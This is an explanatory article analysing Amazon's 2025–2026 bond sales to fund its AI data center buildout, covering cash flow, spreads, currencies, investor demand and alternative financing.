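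The spread compensates lenders for some of the remaining risk. If a default would cost the owner of the 2035 note 60% of the principal, a spread of 0.55% a year would cover a default chance of about 0.9% a year (0.55 divided by 0.6). Companies rated as highly as Amazon have historically defaulted far less often than that. This calculation ignores the other reasons for the spread, but it shows why a fund manager might accept the yield without insisting on more covenants.

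Tight covenants would also be awkward for a bond that thousands of investors can trade, because organizing a vote among scattered bondholders to waive a covenant takes much longer than calling a handful of banks. Bondholders can sell more easily than a bank can if they dislike what Amazon is doing, though possibly at a loss. Amazon has a reason to treat them well as long as it expects to borrow again, because lenders who felt cheated would charge more interest next time. That incentive would be weakest when bondholders needed it most, if Amazon were in serious trouble and had little hope of borrowing again.

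A lender to a single data center would usually ask for much stricter terms. The contract might name the site, release the money only as construction advances, and let the lender take the building if payments stopped. The borrower would then have to spend the money on the data center, but the lender might have little to rely on for repayment except the building and its tenants. The owners of Amazon's notes have no building to seize, but Amazon could still pay their interest with money from its retail and advertising businesses if Project Rainier stood empty.

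## Why did a company with so much income need to borrow?

Amazon earns a lot from its retail, advertising and computing businesses. Its net income for the twelve months to September 2025 was $76.5 billion, about five times what it borrowed that November. But Amazon pays its builders and chip suppliers in cash, and a company buying a lot of equipment can have far less spare cash than profit.

If Amazon pays $6 billion for chips it expects to use for six years, accountants spread the cost over those years, a practice called depreciation. The purchase lowers Amazon's profit by $1 billion a year, but its bank balance falls by the full $6 billion as soon as it pays the supplier.

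Profit can also include gains that bring in no cash. For the second quarter of 2026, Amazon (2026) reported net income of $62.6 billion, including $53.4 billion of pre-tax gains, mainly from its investments in Anthropic. Amazon could not have spent those gains on data centers without selling some of its stake.

Free cash flow avoids both problems:

free cash flow = operating cash flow − net purchases of property and equipment

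### Where the cash went

Each row of this table covers a full year so that it includes one Christmas season. The first two rows come from the results Amazon (2025) published shortly before the bond sale, the next three from its July 2026 results, and the last from its October 2026 results.

| Twelve months to | Operating cash flow ($ billion) | Net purchases of property and equipment ($ billion) | Free cash flow ($ billion) |
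|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 112.7 | 65.0 | 47.7 |
| September 2025 | 130.7 | 115.9 | 14.8 |
| December 2025 | 139.5 | 128.3 | 11.2 |
| March 2026 | 148.5 | 147.3 | 1.2 |
| June 2026 | 161.4 | 169.0 | −7.6 |
| September 2026 | 168.3 | 210.7 | −42.4 |

Over these two years, Amazon's operating cash flow grew by about half, while its purchases of property and equipment more than tripled. In the last year, operating cash flow rose by 29%, according to Amazon, or about $38 billion. Purchases rose by about $95 billion, or about $2.50 for every extra dollar of operating cash flow.

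Some of the growth in operating cash flow resulted from this spending. A 2025 US tax law let companies deduct the full cost of much of their equipment immediately, instead of over several years. Amazon paid $8.3 billion in income taxes in 2025, down from $12.3 billion in 2024, although its profits had risen (Amazon, 2026). The $4 billion drop in taxes accounts for about a sixth of the year's increase in operating cash flow, and Amazon would probably lose much of this benefit if it slowed its spending.

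Amazon's cash flow also turned negative more abruptly than the yearly totals show. Subtracting each row from the next, and adding back the quarter that drops out, gives free cash flow for single quarters. Amazon had a surplus of about $16 billion in the last quarter of 2025, then shortfalls of $17 billion, $8 billion and $33 billion in the first three quarters of 2026. The third-quarter shortfall was equal to nearly four fifths of the $42.4 billion outflow.

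The summer may look worse than it was because some of the bills were probably for earlier deliveries. When Amazon receives equipment before paying for it, the supplier is in effect lending it money, and the purchase doesn't reduce free cash flow until Amazon pays. These unpaid bills grew by $20.6 billion in the first half of 2026 and by $29.3 billion over the twelve months to June. If Amazon had paid for everything as it arrived, free cash flow for those twelve months would have been about −$37 billion instead of −$7.6 billion.

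Free cash flow also leaves out spending on acquisitions and stakes in other companies. Amazon spent $42.0 billion on these in the twelve months to June 2026, over five times its free cash flow shortfall. During the same period, it took on $76.9 billion more long-term debt than it repaid. This covered the shortfall, the acquisitions and the stakes, and added about $25 billion to its cash and securities, with a little left for leases and other small items. The shortfall therefore accounts for only a small part of the borrowing up to June, because Amazon was also buying stakes and borrowing ahead of future spending.

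### From $83 billion to $220 billion

Amazon spent $83.0 billion on property and equipment in 2024 and $131.8 billion in 2025. It also received $3.5 billion from equipment sales and incentives in 2025, which brought its net spending to $128.3 billion. Press reports give the 2025 figure as either $131 billion, which is the total rounded down, or $128 billion, which is the net amount. Neither figure includes data centers that Amazon rents.

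Amazon uses the net figure when it reports quarterly capital expenditure, so that figure is the better one to compare with the company's plans. By that measure, Amazon spent $77.7 billion in 2024 and $128.3 billion in 2025, and it plans to spend about $220 billion in 2026, nearly three times the 2024 amount.

Lenders knew in November 2025 that spending would grow, but not by how much. CRN's *Amazon Q3 Results* (2025) reported that Amazon had spent $89.9 billion in the first nine months and expected about $125 billion for the year. Amazon's chief financial officer, Brian Olsavsky, told analysts that he expected the total to rise in 2026. Amazon announced the $200 billion spending plan the following February, and its shares fell 11% in after-hours trading, according to Fortune (2026).

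In July 2026 Amazon raised its spending plan to $220 billion. Fortune (2026) reported that Jassy blamed higher memory costs and said Amazon would still not have enough capacity to meet demand in 2026 or, in his view, in 2027. The increase was larger than the November bond sale, but if memory prices explain all of it, Amazon got no additional computing capacity for the money. Rising part prices can make a company need more debt even when the number of data centers it plans to build stays the same.

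Amazon kept the $220 billion figure in October. It had spent about $172 billion by the end of September, which leaves roughly $48 billion for the fourth quarter, well below the $75.9 billion it spent in the third. If operating cash flow in the fourth quarter matches the $54.5 billion of a year earlier, Amazon will end 2026 with free cash flow of about −$52 billion. It also expects to spend significantly more in 2027, according to a Chinese account of the October call with investors (鲍, 2026, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*).

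The same thing was happening at other hyperscalers. In June 2026 Epoch AI found that the combined capital expenditure of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. A San Francisco banker told IFR that a few years earlier none of these companies had needed to raise money, because their profits were so large.

### Paying before the customers do

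In his April 2026 letter to shareholders, Jassy blamed the weak free cash flow on the delay of 6 to 24 months between paying for new capacity and billing customers for it. A data center should last more than 30 years once it is running, and the chips, servers and networking gear inside it should last five or six. Amazon therefore pays most of the cost at the start but earns the income over many years.

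For example, Amazon (2026) announced in its first-quarter results that OpenAI had committed to use about two gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's own Trainium chips, but that this use would only begin to build up in 2027. Amazon has to pay for much of the equipment before then.

The delay causes a lasting shortage of cash when Amazon builds much more each year than the year before. If it built the same amount every year, income from older data centers would eventually pay for new ones.

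A hypothetical company builds data centers that cost $10 billion each. It pays for one in the first year, two in the second, and four in each year after that. Each center brings in $3 billion of cash a year for six years, starting the year after the company pays for it.

| Year | Spending ($ billion) | Cash from earlier centers ($ billion) | Free cash flow ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | −10 |
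| 2 | 20 | 3 | −17 |
| 3 | 40 | 9 | −31 |
| 4 | 40 | 21 | −19 |
| 5 | 40 | 33 | −7 |
| 6 | 40 | 45 | 5 |

Each center is a good investment, returning $18 billion on $10 billion spent, but the company still needs $84 billion from other sources during the first five years. Its cash flow begins to recover as soon as spending stops growing, even though it still builds four centers a year.

If each center instead brought in only $1.5 billion a year, or $9 billion in total, the company would lose money on every one. Its free cash flow in the first three years would be −$10 billion, −$18.5 billion and −$35.5 billion. Those figures are close enough to the profitable case that an outsider looking only at free cash flow would struggle to tell the two companies apart. Amazon's −$42.4 billion is therefore weak evidence about whether its data centers are a good investment.

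Jassy justifies the spending partly by comparing it with AWS's early growth, which also reduced free cash flow. In the letter he recalls that a senior colleague asked at a 2014 planning meeting why Amazon was in the business at all. AWS is now Amazon's most profitable division. The precedent is encouraging, but it is a single case, cited by a chief executive defending his own spending. Jassy also wrote that customers had already committed to a substantial portion of the capacity AWS was paying for in 2026, much of which would earn money in 2027 and 2028.

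### What $15 billion buys

The November notes equaled about 12% of Amazon's net capital expenditure in 2025, or roughly six weeks of spending, and about 7% of its planned spending for 2026, or 25 days. At the pace of the third quarter of 2026, Amazon would spend that amount in 18 days.

The loan can also be measured by the computing capacity it could buy. The industry measures data centers by the electricity they can use, and one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Foxconn, a Taiwanese company that assembles AI servers, puts the cost of a one-gigawatt data center using Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips at up to $47 billion, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. At that price, $15 billion buys about a third of a gigawatt.

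Most of the money would go on equipment. Foxconn's estimate includes up to 3,557 server racks at about $9.1 million each, or some $32 billion, and about $15 billion for everything else. Epoch AI reached a similar total of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. Estimates at the time of the bond sale varied more widely. The research firm Bernstein put the cost at around $35 billion and Nvidia at $50 billion to $60 billion, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). At those costs, $15 billion buys between 0.25 and 0.43 gigawatts.

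Amazon probably spends less per gigawatt than Foxconn's figure implies. AWS added 3.9 gigawatts of power capacity in 2025, according to Amazon. At Foxconn's $47 billion per gigawatt, that would have cost $183 billion, more than the $128 billion Amazon spent on everything, including warehouses. Foxconn's estimate and a cost model by Epoch AI both assume Nvidia hardware, but Amazon fills many of its racks with its own chips, which Jassy says offer better performance for the price. Amazon also rents some buildings, and it may count power connected before the chips are installed.

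Dividing all of Amazon's 2025 spending by the 3.9 gigawatts AWS added that year gives about $33 billion per gigawatt. At that price, the bond sale would pay for a little under half a gigawatt, or about 12% of what AWS added. The sale was large for the bond market but small compared with Amazon's construction program.

### Amazon's borrowing before 2025

Amazon had borrowed heavily before, though less often. It sold $6 billion of notes in 2014 and $17 billion in 2017, the year it bought the grocery chain Whole Foods. It sold another $10 billion in 2020, $18.5 billion in 2021 and $21 billion in two sales in 2022. By the end of 2025, it had repaid $19.5 billion of this $72.5 billion total. In January 2023 it also borrowed $8 billion from banks for up to a year, and it repaid the loan by the end of 2023.

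In the years before the November 2025 sale, Amazon mostly paid down debt. It took on no new long-term debt in 2024 and repaid $9.2 billion. By September 2025 its long-term debt, not counting what was due within a year, had fallen to $50.7 billion. The November sale was therefore a change of direction, even though Amazon had sold a larger amount of bonds in 2021.

Amazon could borrow at much lower interest rates in 2021. The notes from that year that it had not yet repaid at the end of 2025 had coupons of 1.00% to 3.25%, compared with 3.900% to 5.550% on the November notes. Amazon gained by borrowing before rates rose, at its lenders' expense. At the end of 2025, its $68.0 billion of notes had a market value of about $61.1 billion, largely because so many of them paid less than new bonds.

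### Could Amazon have waited?

Amazon did not appear to need to borrow in November 2025. At the end of September, it had $94.2 billion, made up of $66.9 billion in cash and equivalents and $27.3 billion in securities it could sell. That total was almost twice its long-term debt. Amazon could also draw on $20 billion of unused bank credit.

Amazon already needed much of that money to pay its bills. Shoppers pay Amazon before it pays its suppliers, so it always holds cash that it will soon have to pay out. At the end of September, it owed $106.0 billion in unpaid bills. Its total debts due within a year, including those bills, were $195.2 billion, against $196.9 billion in cash, securities, inventory and other assets that it could expect to turn into cash in that time. Amazon was in no danger, because money from customers kept coming in, but it could not have spent the whole $94.2 billion on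 data centers.

Amazon held $123.0 billion in cash and securities at the end of June 2026. If it had spent the same amount without raising $81.9 billion of long-term debt since November 2025, it would have had about $41 billion. The third quarter's shortfall would have reduced that to less than $8 billion, before any acquisitions that summer.

Amazon could have put off borrowing for several months, but probably not for a year. It could have waited longer by buying fewer stakes in other companies. It spent $39.8 billion on acquisitions and investments in the first half of 2026. Without them, it would still have had about $47 billion at the end of September, half of what it had a year earlier, with an even larger construction budget ahead.

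Amazon would have saved very little by waiting to borrow. In the third quarter of 2025, it earned $1.1 billion of interest, or about 4.7% a year on its cash and securities. It paid about the same rate on the new notes, so at first it could hold the borrowed money almost for free. By the first half of 2026, its return had fallen to roughly 3.7%. At that rate, holding $15 billion of borrowed money costs about $150 million a year after subtracting the interest earned, so waiting six months would have saved about $75 million.

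A small rise in borrowing costs could have cancelled that saving. The notes have a size-weighted average term of about 16 years, so each extra basis point of yield would cost Amazon about $24 million over their lives. If yields had risen by just over three basis points during the six months, Amazon would have lost money by waiting. This estimate doesn't discount future payments, and doing so would raise the break-even point somewhat.

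The case for borrowing early does not depend on predicting yields, which might have fallen instead. A company that waits until it runs short of cash has to accept whatever terms lenders offer or stop building. Amazon still had plenty in November 2025, so it could have called off the sale if it disliked the price.

JPMorgan made a similar case, calling the moment "opportune". Its analysts argued that adding debt would give Amazon more flexibility in how it funded itself, according to Sun (2025). They also expected borrowing for AI to help push sales of US investment-grade bonds to a record $1.81 trillion in 2026. If they were right, Amazon had good reason to borrow early, before more companies were competing for the same lenders. JPMorgan had an interest in giving this advice because it stood to earn fees from the sale, but Amazon's cash figures also support the case for borrowing.

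Amazon could also have avoided debt by building more slowly. *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to its accounts, lists $84.8 billion of purchases that Amazon could not cancel at the end of 2025, of which only $19.9 billion was due in 2026. Even if all of that $19.9 billion was for data centers, which is unlikely, it was about a tenth of the $200 billion plan. Amazon could generally cancel its ordinary open orders.

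If Amazon had slowed its data center construction, it might have lost customers to Microsoft or Google, because AWS was already short of capacity. Jassy wrote that Amazon would not be conservative because it meant to lead the market. The company could easily afford the November loan, since the interest of about $700 million a year was less than 1% of its operating profit in 2025.

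## How did the terms change as Amazon kept borrowing?

Amazon borrowed about $98 billion more through six bond sales in five currencies between March and September 2026. The coupon on its ten-year dollar notes rose from 4.650% in November 2025 to 5.300% in July 2026, partly because the US government's own borrowing costs had risen and partly because lenders wanted a larger spread.

### From dollars to sterling

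| Date | Amount | In US dollars ($ billion) | Number of notes | Longest maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 November 2025 | $15 billion | 15.0 | 6 | 40 years |
| 10 March 2026 | $37 billion | 37.0 | 11 | 50 years |
| 11 March 2026 | €14.5 billion | 16.8 | 8 | 38 years |
| May 2026 | 2.82 billion Swiss francs | about 3.5 | 6 | 25 years |
| 8 June 2026 | C$14 billion | about 10 | 5 | 30 years |
| 7 July 2026 | $25 billion | 25.0 | 8 | 40 years |
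| 9 September 2026 | £4.25 billion | 5.8 | 4 | 19 years |

The dollar value of the Swiss sale assumes an exchange rate of about $1.25 to the franc.

The day before Amazon's March bond sale, oil prices jumped by 30% because of the war with Iran, and no company could sell new bonds in the United States, according to IFR. Markets calmed overnight after President Trump hinted that the war might end soon. The banks announced the dollar and euro notes together at about 7:30 in the morning in New York, too late to price the euro notes that day. They accepted the risk of another night of war news because they wanted the dollar sale to influence the euro sale.

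Amazon first aimed to raise $25 billion to $30 billion in a dollar bond sale, but borrowed $37 billion after investors ordered about $126 billion of notes, according to TTNews' *Amazon Raises $37B From US Bond Sale That Could Hit $50B*. The next day it raised €14.5 billion, which GlobalCapital's *Amazon delivers record breaking euro bond debut* (2026) called the largest euro bond sale by any company. The two sales raised a total of $53.8 billion, breaking the corporate record of $49 billion that the phone company Verizon had held since 2013. IFR linked them to both Amazon's data center construction and its plan to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI.

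In May Amazon sold its first Swiss franc notes. The Swiss news agency AWP (2026) listed coupons from 0.835% on a three-year note to 2.0825% on one lasting almost 25 years. The Next Web's *Amazon raises C$14 billion in the largest Canadian dollar bond sale* reported that Amazon's June borrowing was the most any company had raised in a single Canadian dollar bond sale. Alphabet had set the previous record of C$8.5 billion a month earlier. Robert Schiffman and Alex Reid of Bloomberg Intelligence took Amazon's quick return to the market as a sign that it would spend meaningfully more on AI in 2027 than the $200 billion then expected for 2026.

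Amazon borrowed $25 billion more from American lenders in July and sold its first sterling notes in September. The three-year note yielded about 5.2% and the 19-year note about 6.7%, according to Bahceli's *Amazon raises almost $6 billion in first sterling bond sale*.

The other terms barely changed. On the March dollar notes, the banks earned $84.7 million, or about 23 cents for every $100, the same rate as in November. The sterling notes were again senior unsecured debt, and Credit Flow Research's *LAUNCHED* (2026) gives the same seven possible uses for the money that Amazon had listed in November. Amazon also kept the right to repay each note at its principal during the last one to six months of its term. Lenders seem to have asked for more yield, but not more protection, as Amazon's debt grew.

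### Why borrow in five currencies?

Many funds limit how much they lend to any one company. A fund with $10 billion and a limit of 2% can hold at most $200 million of Amazon's bonds, even if its managers are sure that Amazon will repay. A British pension fund that buys only sterling bonds would have owned none of Amazon's debt before September 2026, so it could buy up to its full limit.

Borrowing in other currencies also keeps down the cost of Amazon's dollar bonds. Suppose Amazon could borrow $25 billion at a spread of 80 basis points, but would have to offer 85 to borrow $30 billion. Every buyer would get the higher spread, including those who would have accepted 80, so the yearly cost of the spread would rise from $200 million to $255 million. The additional $55 million amounts to a spread of 110 basis points on the last $5 billion. Amazon would do better to borrow that $5 billion in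 another currency, as long as the spread there, once converted into dollars, was below 110.

The Next Web's *Amazon sells its first sterling bonds, taking 2026 borrowing past $92bn* (2026) describes a similar logic, in which a company that needs this much money borrows what it can in each market at an acceptable spread. Different markets also suit different maturities. British pension funds and insurers are natural buyers of a 19-year sterling note, though nobody has published a list of who bought Amazon's.

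Low coupons abroad are a weaker reason to borrow there than they seem. Within four months, Amazon sold three-year bonds at 0.835% in Swiss francs, 3.4% in Canadian dollars, 4.6% in US dollars and about 5.2% in pounds. The rates differ mainly because interest rates differ among the four countries, not because lenders thought Amazon was more likely to default in one currency than another. The Swiss government could borrow for three years at about 0.15%, while the British government paid about 4.7%.

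If Amazon turns borrowed francs into dollars, it will need francs later to repay the loan. Suppose one franc costs $1.25, and one-year interest rates are 1% in francs and 4.5% in dollars. Amazon borrows 100 francs and exchanges them for $125. A year later it owes 101 francs. If the exchange rate has not changed, these cost $126.25, and Amazon has paid only 1% interest in dollars. If the franc has risen to $1.293, they cost about $130.60, and Amazon has paid the same 4.5% as on a dollar loan.

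Amazon could remove this risk by agreeing with a bank in advance on a price for the francs. But the bank would quote a price close to $1.293. If it offered $1.25, anyone could borrow francs, lend dollars and keep the difference without risk. Most of the apparent saving therefore disappears once a borrower protects itself against currency movements. A saving of a few basis points may remain when lenders in one market want Amazon's bonds more than lenders in another.

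Amazon has less need for such contracts when it borrows in a currency it already earns. It sells to shoppers in Britain, Germany and Canada, so it can pay interest in pounds, euros and Canadian dollars from those sales. Debt in those currencies reduces its exposure to exchange rates. A fall in the pound, for example, would shrink both its British income and its British interest bill in dollar terms.

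The Canadian sale shows that changing currency can have little effect on the premium Amazon pays over government bonds. According to Amazon, the three-, ten- and 30-year notes paid 40, 80 and 110 basis points more than Canadian government bonds. A month later, Amazon's US dollar notes with those maturities had the same spreads over Treasuries. The ten-year coupon was nearly a percentage point lower in Canada, at 4.350%, because the Canadian government could borrow more cheaply than the US government.

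Spreads in different currencies are not always comparable. Amazon's nine-year franc note had a spread of 109 basis points over Swiss government bonds, well above the 80 on its ten-year dollar note. But its spread was only 85 over the rate at which banks swap fixed for floating interest in francs. Swiss government bonds yield unusually little, which makes any company's spread over them look wide. Comparing notes in the same currency is the safest way to see whether Amazon's credit became more expensive.

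### November and July, maturity by maturity

Amazon sold dollar notes of six similar maturities in both November 2025 and July 2026. The July spreads come from *Amazon secures $25 billion for AI buildout as bond demand cools* (2026), and the coupons from Gibson Dunn (2026), the law firm that represented Amazon in the sale.

The March column is an estimate that assumes the banks cut every spread by 25 basis points, as they did for the 50-year note. Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) files to sell corporate debt* lists the opening spreads, such as 100 basis points for the ten-year note and 155 for the 50-year note. TTNews reported that the 50-year note ended at 130.

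| Maturity | Spread, November (basis points) | Spread, March (estimate) | Spread, July | Coupon, November | Coupon, July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 30 | 40 | 40 | 3.900% | 4.600% |
| 5 years | 40 | 55 | 55 | 4.100% | 4.800% |
| 7 years | 47 | 65 | 70 | 4.350% | 5.100% |
| 10 years | 55 | 75 | 80 | 4.650% | 5.300% |
| 30 years | 75 | 105 | 110 | 5.450% | 6.100% |
| 40 years | 85 | 120 | 125 | 5.550% | 6.250% |

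Between November and July, the coupons rose by 65 to 75 basis points at every maturity, but the share due to Amazon's wider spread over Treasuries varied. On the three-year note, the spread accounts for only 10 of the 70 basis points, and higher Treasury yields account for about 60. The spread accounts for 25 of the 65 basis points on the ten-year note and 40 of the 70 on the 40-year note. These figures could be off by about 5 basis points because the banks round coupons down.

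The six July notes in the table total $21.5 billion. By the same calculation, they cost Amazon about $148 million a year more than they would have at November's coupons. About $51 million of that, roughly a third, comes from wider spreads. The other $97 million comes from higher Treasury yields, which would have raised costs for any company that borrowed in dollars that summer.

Spreads widened most on the long notes, which had larger spreads to begin with. The increase was between a third and a half of the November spread at every maturity, so lenders seem to have raised the cost of Amazon's debt at all maturities. A more complicated explanation is that lenders may still have been confident about 2029 but less sure about 2066.

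Heavy corporate borrowing can also raise government yields, so the two parts of the coupon are not fully separate. Bank of America's analysts wrote that Amazon's July sale helped push the ten-year Treasury yield up by 8 basis points that day, according to Fortune. If so, Amazon and its rivals caused a small part of the rise in the government's borrowing costs.

If the March estimate is about right, most of the rise in Amazon's spread had happened by then. Between November and March, Amazon announced a $200 billion spending plan, other hyperscalers sold tens of billions of dollars of bonds, and the war began. From March to July, the spreads rose by no more than about 5 basis points.

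Amazon's July spread could be close to March's despite the large concession if its older bonds had gained value since March. Fortune put the July concession at 18 to 21 basis points on the longest notes, while concessions in the week of the November sale had been minimal. A 40-year spread of 125 basis points with a concession of about 20 implies that comparable Amazon bonds had been trading at around 105, well below the 120 estimated for the March sale. Investors who bought in March would have made a profit by early July, and Amazon had to give new buyers much the same terms as before.

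Amazon pays for a concession over the whole life of a bond. On the $2.25 billion 40-year note, 20 basis points comes to $4.5 million a year, or $180 million by 2066.

The seven fixed-rate notes from July cost Amazon about $1.3 billion a year in interest. Their average coupon is 5.39%, compared with 4.68% for the November notes. Amazon also sold $750 million of three-year notes whose interest rises and falls with SOFR, a rate for overnight loans backed by Treasuries, so it will pay less on them if interest rates drop.

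### Did lenders lose interest?

Press reports on bond demand often mix peak orders with the orders that remained at the final price. GlobalCapital's *The hyperscaler hype could be fading* gives both figures for July, which allows a fair comparison with November and September.

| Sale | Peak orders | Peak as a multiple of the sale | Final orders | Final as a multiple of the sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
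| November 2025, $15 billion | $80 billion | 5.3 | about $40 billion | 2.7 |
| July 2026, $25 billion | $62 billion | 2.5 | about $41 billion | 1.6 |
| September 2026, £4.25 billion | about £12 billion | 2.8 | £10.65 billion | 2.5 |

Demand in July was weaker than in November, both at its peak and at the final price. The September sterling sale was much better covered at the final price than the July sale. News reports describe both as 2.5 times covered, but the July figure is based on peak orders and the September figure on final orders.

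Relative to its size, the March dollar sale drew demand between that of the November and July sales. Orders peaked at $126 billion, 3.4 times what Amazon borrowed. Bank of America put the multiple at 3.2, which implies about $118 billion of orders and may reflect a count at a different time of day. IFR reported total orders of $158 billion for both currencies. Subtracting the dollar peak leaves about $32 billion for the euro notes, or about 1.9 times the amount sold, if both counts date from the same stage.

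Investors were about as sensitive to price in July as in November. In July the banks cut the spread on the 40-year note by 20 basis points and lost about a third of their orders, or 1.7% for each basis point. The final July book was thin because it started smaller relative to the sale. In September the banks cut the spread by about 16 basis points and lost only 11% of orders, or 0.7% per basis point, close to the average that Hotchkiss and colleagues found for American bonds.

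"Investors are pushing back," Bank of America wrote after the July sale. The bank said the new bonds had performed worse than any hyperscaler's since Meta borrowed $30 billion in October 2025. Headlines repeated the warning but mostly omitted the rest of the note, in which the bank said that the pushback was not too significant so far, that investors already expected most of the heavy spending, and that demand was robust.

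The amounts support the milder reading. In November, investors still wanted about $40 billion of Amazon's notes at the final price. By July, they had bought $52 billion in the two earlier dollar sales and were ready to buy another $41 billion. Even allowing for inflated orders, they were willing to lend Amazon far more in total than eight months before, though at a higher spread, as one would expect when a borrower seeks more money.

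Demand probably weakened mainly because too few companies were selling too many bonds. Bank of America counted $270 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026 by early July, compared with $136 billion in all of 2025. Bloomberg, using a wider definition, counted about $335 billion worldwide, according to Transport Topics. Nvidia and the rocket company SpaceX each borrowed $25 billion in June, and SpaceX's bonds then lost value, which gave buyers of the next large technology deal a reason to be careful.

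Orders for other companies' bonds hardly fell, which suggests that investors had not turned away from corporate bonds in general. Orders for high-grade American bonds in 2026 averaged 4.1 times the amount on sale up to Amazon's March deal and about four times up to its July one, while Amazon's own multiple fell from 3.4 in March to 2.5 in July. The comparison is imperfect because very large sales tend to have lower multiples, but Amazon's July sale drew a lower multiple than its March one despite being a third smaller.

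The November sale is some evidence against the supply explanation. Hyperscalers had already sold $88 billion of bonds between September and mid-November 2025, according to the financial news service 9fin, and Amazon still paid a low spread. Perhaps investors had room for the first of these bonds but less for later ones. Amazon also hadn't sold dollar bonds for three years, so funds owned relatively little of its debt.

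War and higher interest rates affect the coupon more than the spread. War can raise oil prices and inflation, which pushes up government yields. It also adds to the US deficit, so the Treasury has to sell more bonds. Yahoo Finance reported in March that competition from AI borrowers was already forcing the Treasury to make its bonds more attractive. Mark Clegg, a trader at Allspring, told Bloomberg before the March sale that conditions used to change week by week but were now changing "hour by hour."

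Amazon's spread grew even though higher yields can also attract investors to corporate bonds. Robert Tipp of the asset manager PGIM argued in March that the credit quality of government bonds was declining, that companies had clearer reasons to protect theirs, and that rising yields encouraged investors to switch from government to corporate bonds. Enough switching would have narrowed Amazon's spread even as its coupon rose, but any such effect was too weak to offset the extra supply.

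Doubts about Amazon's finances may also have played a part, because its free cash flow was turning negative when it was borrowing the most. But its credit ratings had not fallen by September 2026, when they were A1, AA and AA-, all with stable outlooks. In November 2025, Amazon had listed its Moody's rating as "A1(+)", and the plus sign probably meant that Moody's was considering an upgrade. If so, Amazon had since lost a chance of a better rating.

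Bond prices alone cannot distinguish between these explanations, because a fund manager who already owns enough Amazon bonds and one who thinks Amazon owes too much will both ask for a higher yield. Gordon Shannon, a partner at TwentyFour Asset Management, said the sterling sale showed "demand is not unlimited" and pointed to concern about how steadily the hyperscalers were borrowing. Alphabet's sterling sale in February had attracted orders worth five times its size, twice Amazon's multiple. But Alphabet went first, when British funds owned no sterling bonds from any hyperscaler, so part of the gap may have come from novelty.

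### Did Amazon say it would stop?

Investors who have just bought a bond do not want the borrower to sell more a month later, because the new supply could lower the price of the bonds they own. A borrower can get better terms if it persuades them that it will not sell more for a while. Reports of the July sale describe a signal that Amazon would hold off, but they differ on what it covered.

SiliconANGLE's *Amazon launches $25B bond sale to fund AI infrastructure* (2026) reported that Amazon had told the banks it did not plan to borrow again in 2026, and *Amazon secures $25 billion for AI buildout as bond demand cools* also described the sale as Amazon's last debt of the year. Bloomberg's own story, carried by Transport Topics, was narrower. It cited unnamed people with knowledge of the matter, who said the sale met Amazon's needs for *US dollar* funding in 2026 and that any further dollar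 sales would be "opportunistic," meaning that Amazon would borrow only if the terms were attractive.

The narrower version is more credible. The other two articles relied on Bloomberg for details of the sale and could easily have dropped the qualification, although Bloomberg may also have changed its wording during the day. The narrower version also fits what Amazon did next, because the sterling sale in September was not in dollars and so contradicted only the broader version.

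Amazon borrowed dollars again in December, pricing $13 billion of convertible notes, which lenders may exchange for shares or their value at a preset price, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Amazon prices $13 billion convertible bond sale*. The word "opportunistic" is vague enough to allow that and almost anything else, and lenders who accepted a lower yield in July because they expected no more dollar debt that year had no way to hold Amazon to that expectation. They might reasonably give less weight to a similar signal next time.

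Bank of America had already called the July sale a "surprise" and said it should add to the uncertainty about how much hyperscalers would borrow. To avoid paying a concession for surprises, a company could publish a borrowing plan, as governments do. But a plan would leave Amazon less free to wait for a good day to sell, and that freedom had some value in a year with a war.

### Adding up the debt

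Amazon's ordinary bond sales in 2026 total about $98 billion: $37.0 billion and $16.8 billion in March, $3.5 billion in May, $10 billion in June, $25 billion in July and $5.8 billion in September. Including the $15 billion from November 2025, Amazon borrowed about $113 billion in ten months.

Amazon's accounts show that it raised $81.9 billion of long-term debt between November 2025 and the end of June 2026. Its bond sales over those months add up to about $82 billion, so bonds make up essentially all of that debt.

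Most of the conflicting totals in the press cover different periods. Bank of America's $92 billion is for 2026 up to the July sale, and The Next Web repeated that figure as the total before the sterling notes. Bloomberg's "more than $100 billion" covers the year to July, which includes the November sale. The Next Web's June figure of more than $70 billion since the start of 2025 fits the sales before the Canadian one. The Next Web also reported in September that Amazon's total borrowing had passed $225 billion, far more than these bond sales combined. That number may include leases or other commitments.

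Amazon also repays old debt, so the total it owes does not rise by the full amount it borrows. At the end of 2025, it owed about $69 billion in principal on its long-term debt. Adding the $98 billion and subtracting the $2.75 billion note that fell due in May gives about $164 billion at the end of September 2026, excluding leases, short-term loans and changes in exchange rates. The convertible notes would bring the total to about $177 billion, roughly three times the $58 billion Amazon owed at the end of October 2025.

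## Why sell ordinary bonds rather than raise the money another way?

Ordinary bonds let Amazon borrow cheaply and keep full control of its data centers. But its shareholders bear nearly all the risk, because Amazon must repay the bonds from its other businesses if a data center fails. Other technology companies have paid more to pass some of that risk to outsiders, and Amazon turned to convertible notes in December 2026.

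| Method | Yearly cost | Who loses first if the data center fails | What shows on the balance sheet | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own cash | Lost interest, about 3.7% for Amazon in early 2026 | Shareholders | Less cash, more equipment | Microsoft |
| Ordinary bonds | 4.6% to 6.25% for Amazon in July 2026 | Shareholders | The whole debt | Amazon |
| Lease | Rent, including the owner's profit | The tenant during the lease, the owner afterwards | The rent the tenant has committed to pay | SpaceX |
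| Separate company | Usually more than the tenant's own bonds | Outside investors, except for what the tenant guarantees | Often only the tenant's stake and its lease | Meta |
| New shares | A permanent share of the profits | Old and new shareholders | No debt | Anthropic |
| Convertible notes | A low coupon, plus a payout if the shares rise far enough | Shareholders | The debt | Amazon |

### Cash, bonds and bank loans

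If a company spends $10 billion on a data center that turns out to be worth $4 billion, its shareholders lose $6 billion whether it paid in cash or sold ordinary bonds. With bonds, the company still owes the full $10 billion and has to get the other $6 billion from elsewhere. The bondholders lose money only if the company as a whole cannot pay, so they can lend to Amazon at a low rate without knowing much about any particular building.

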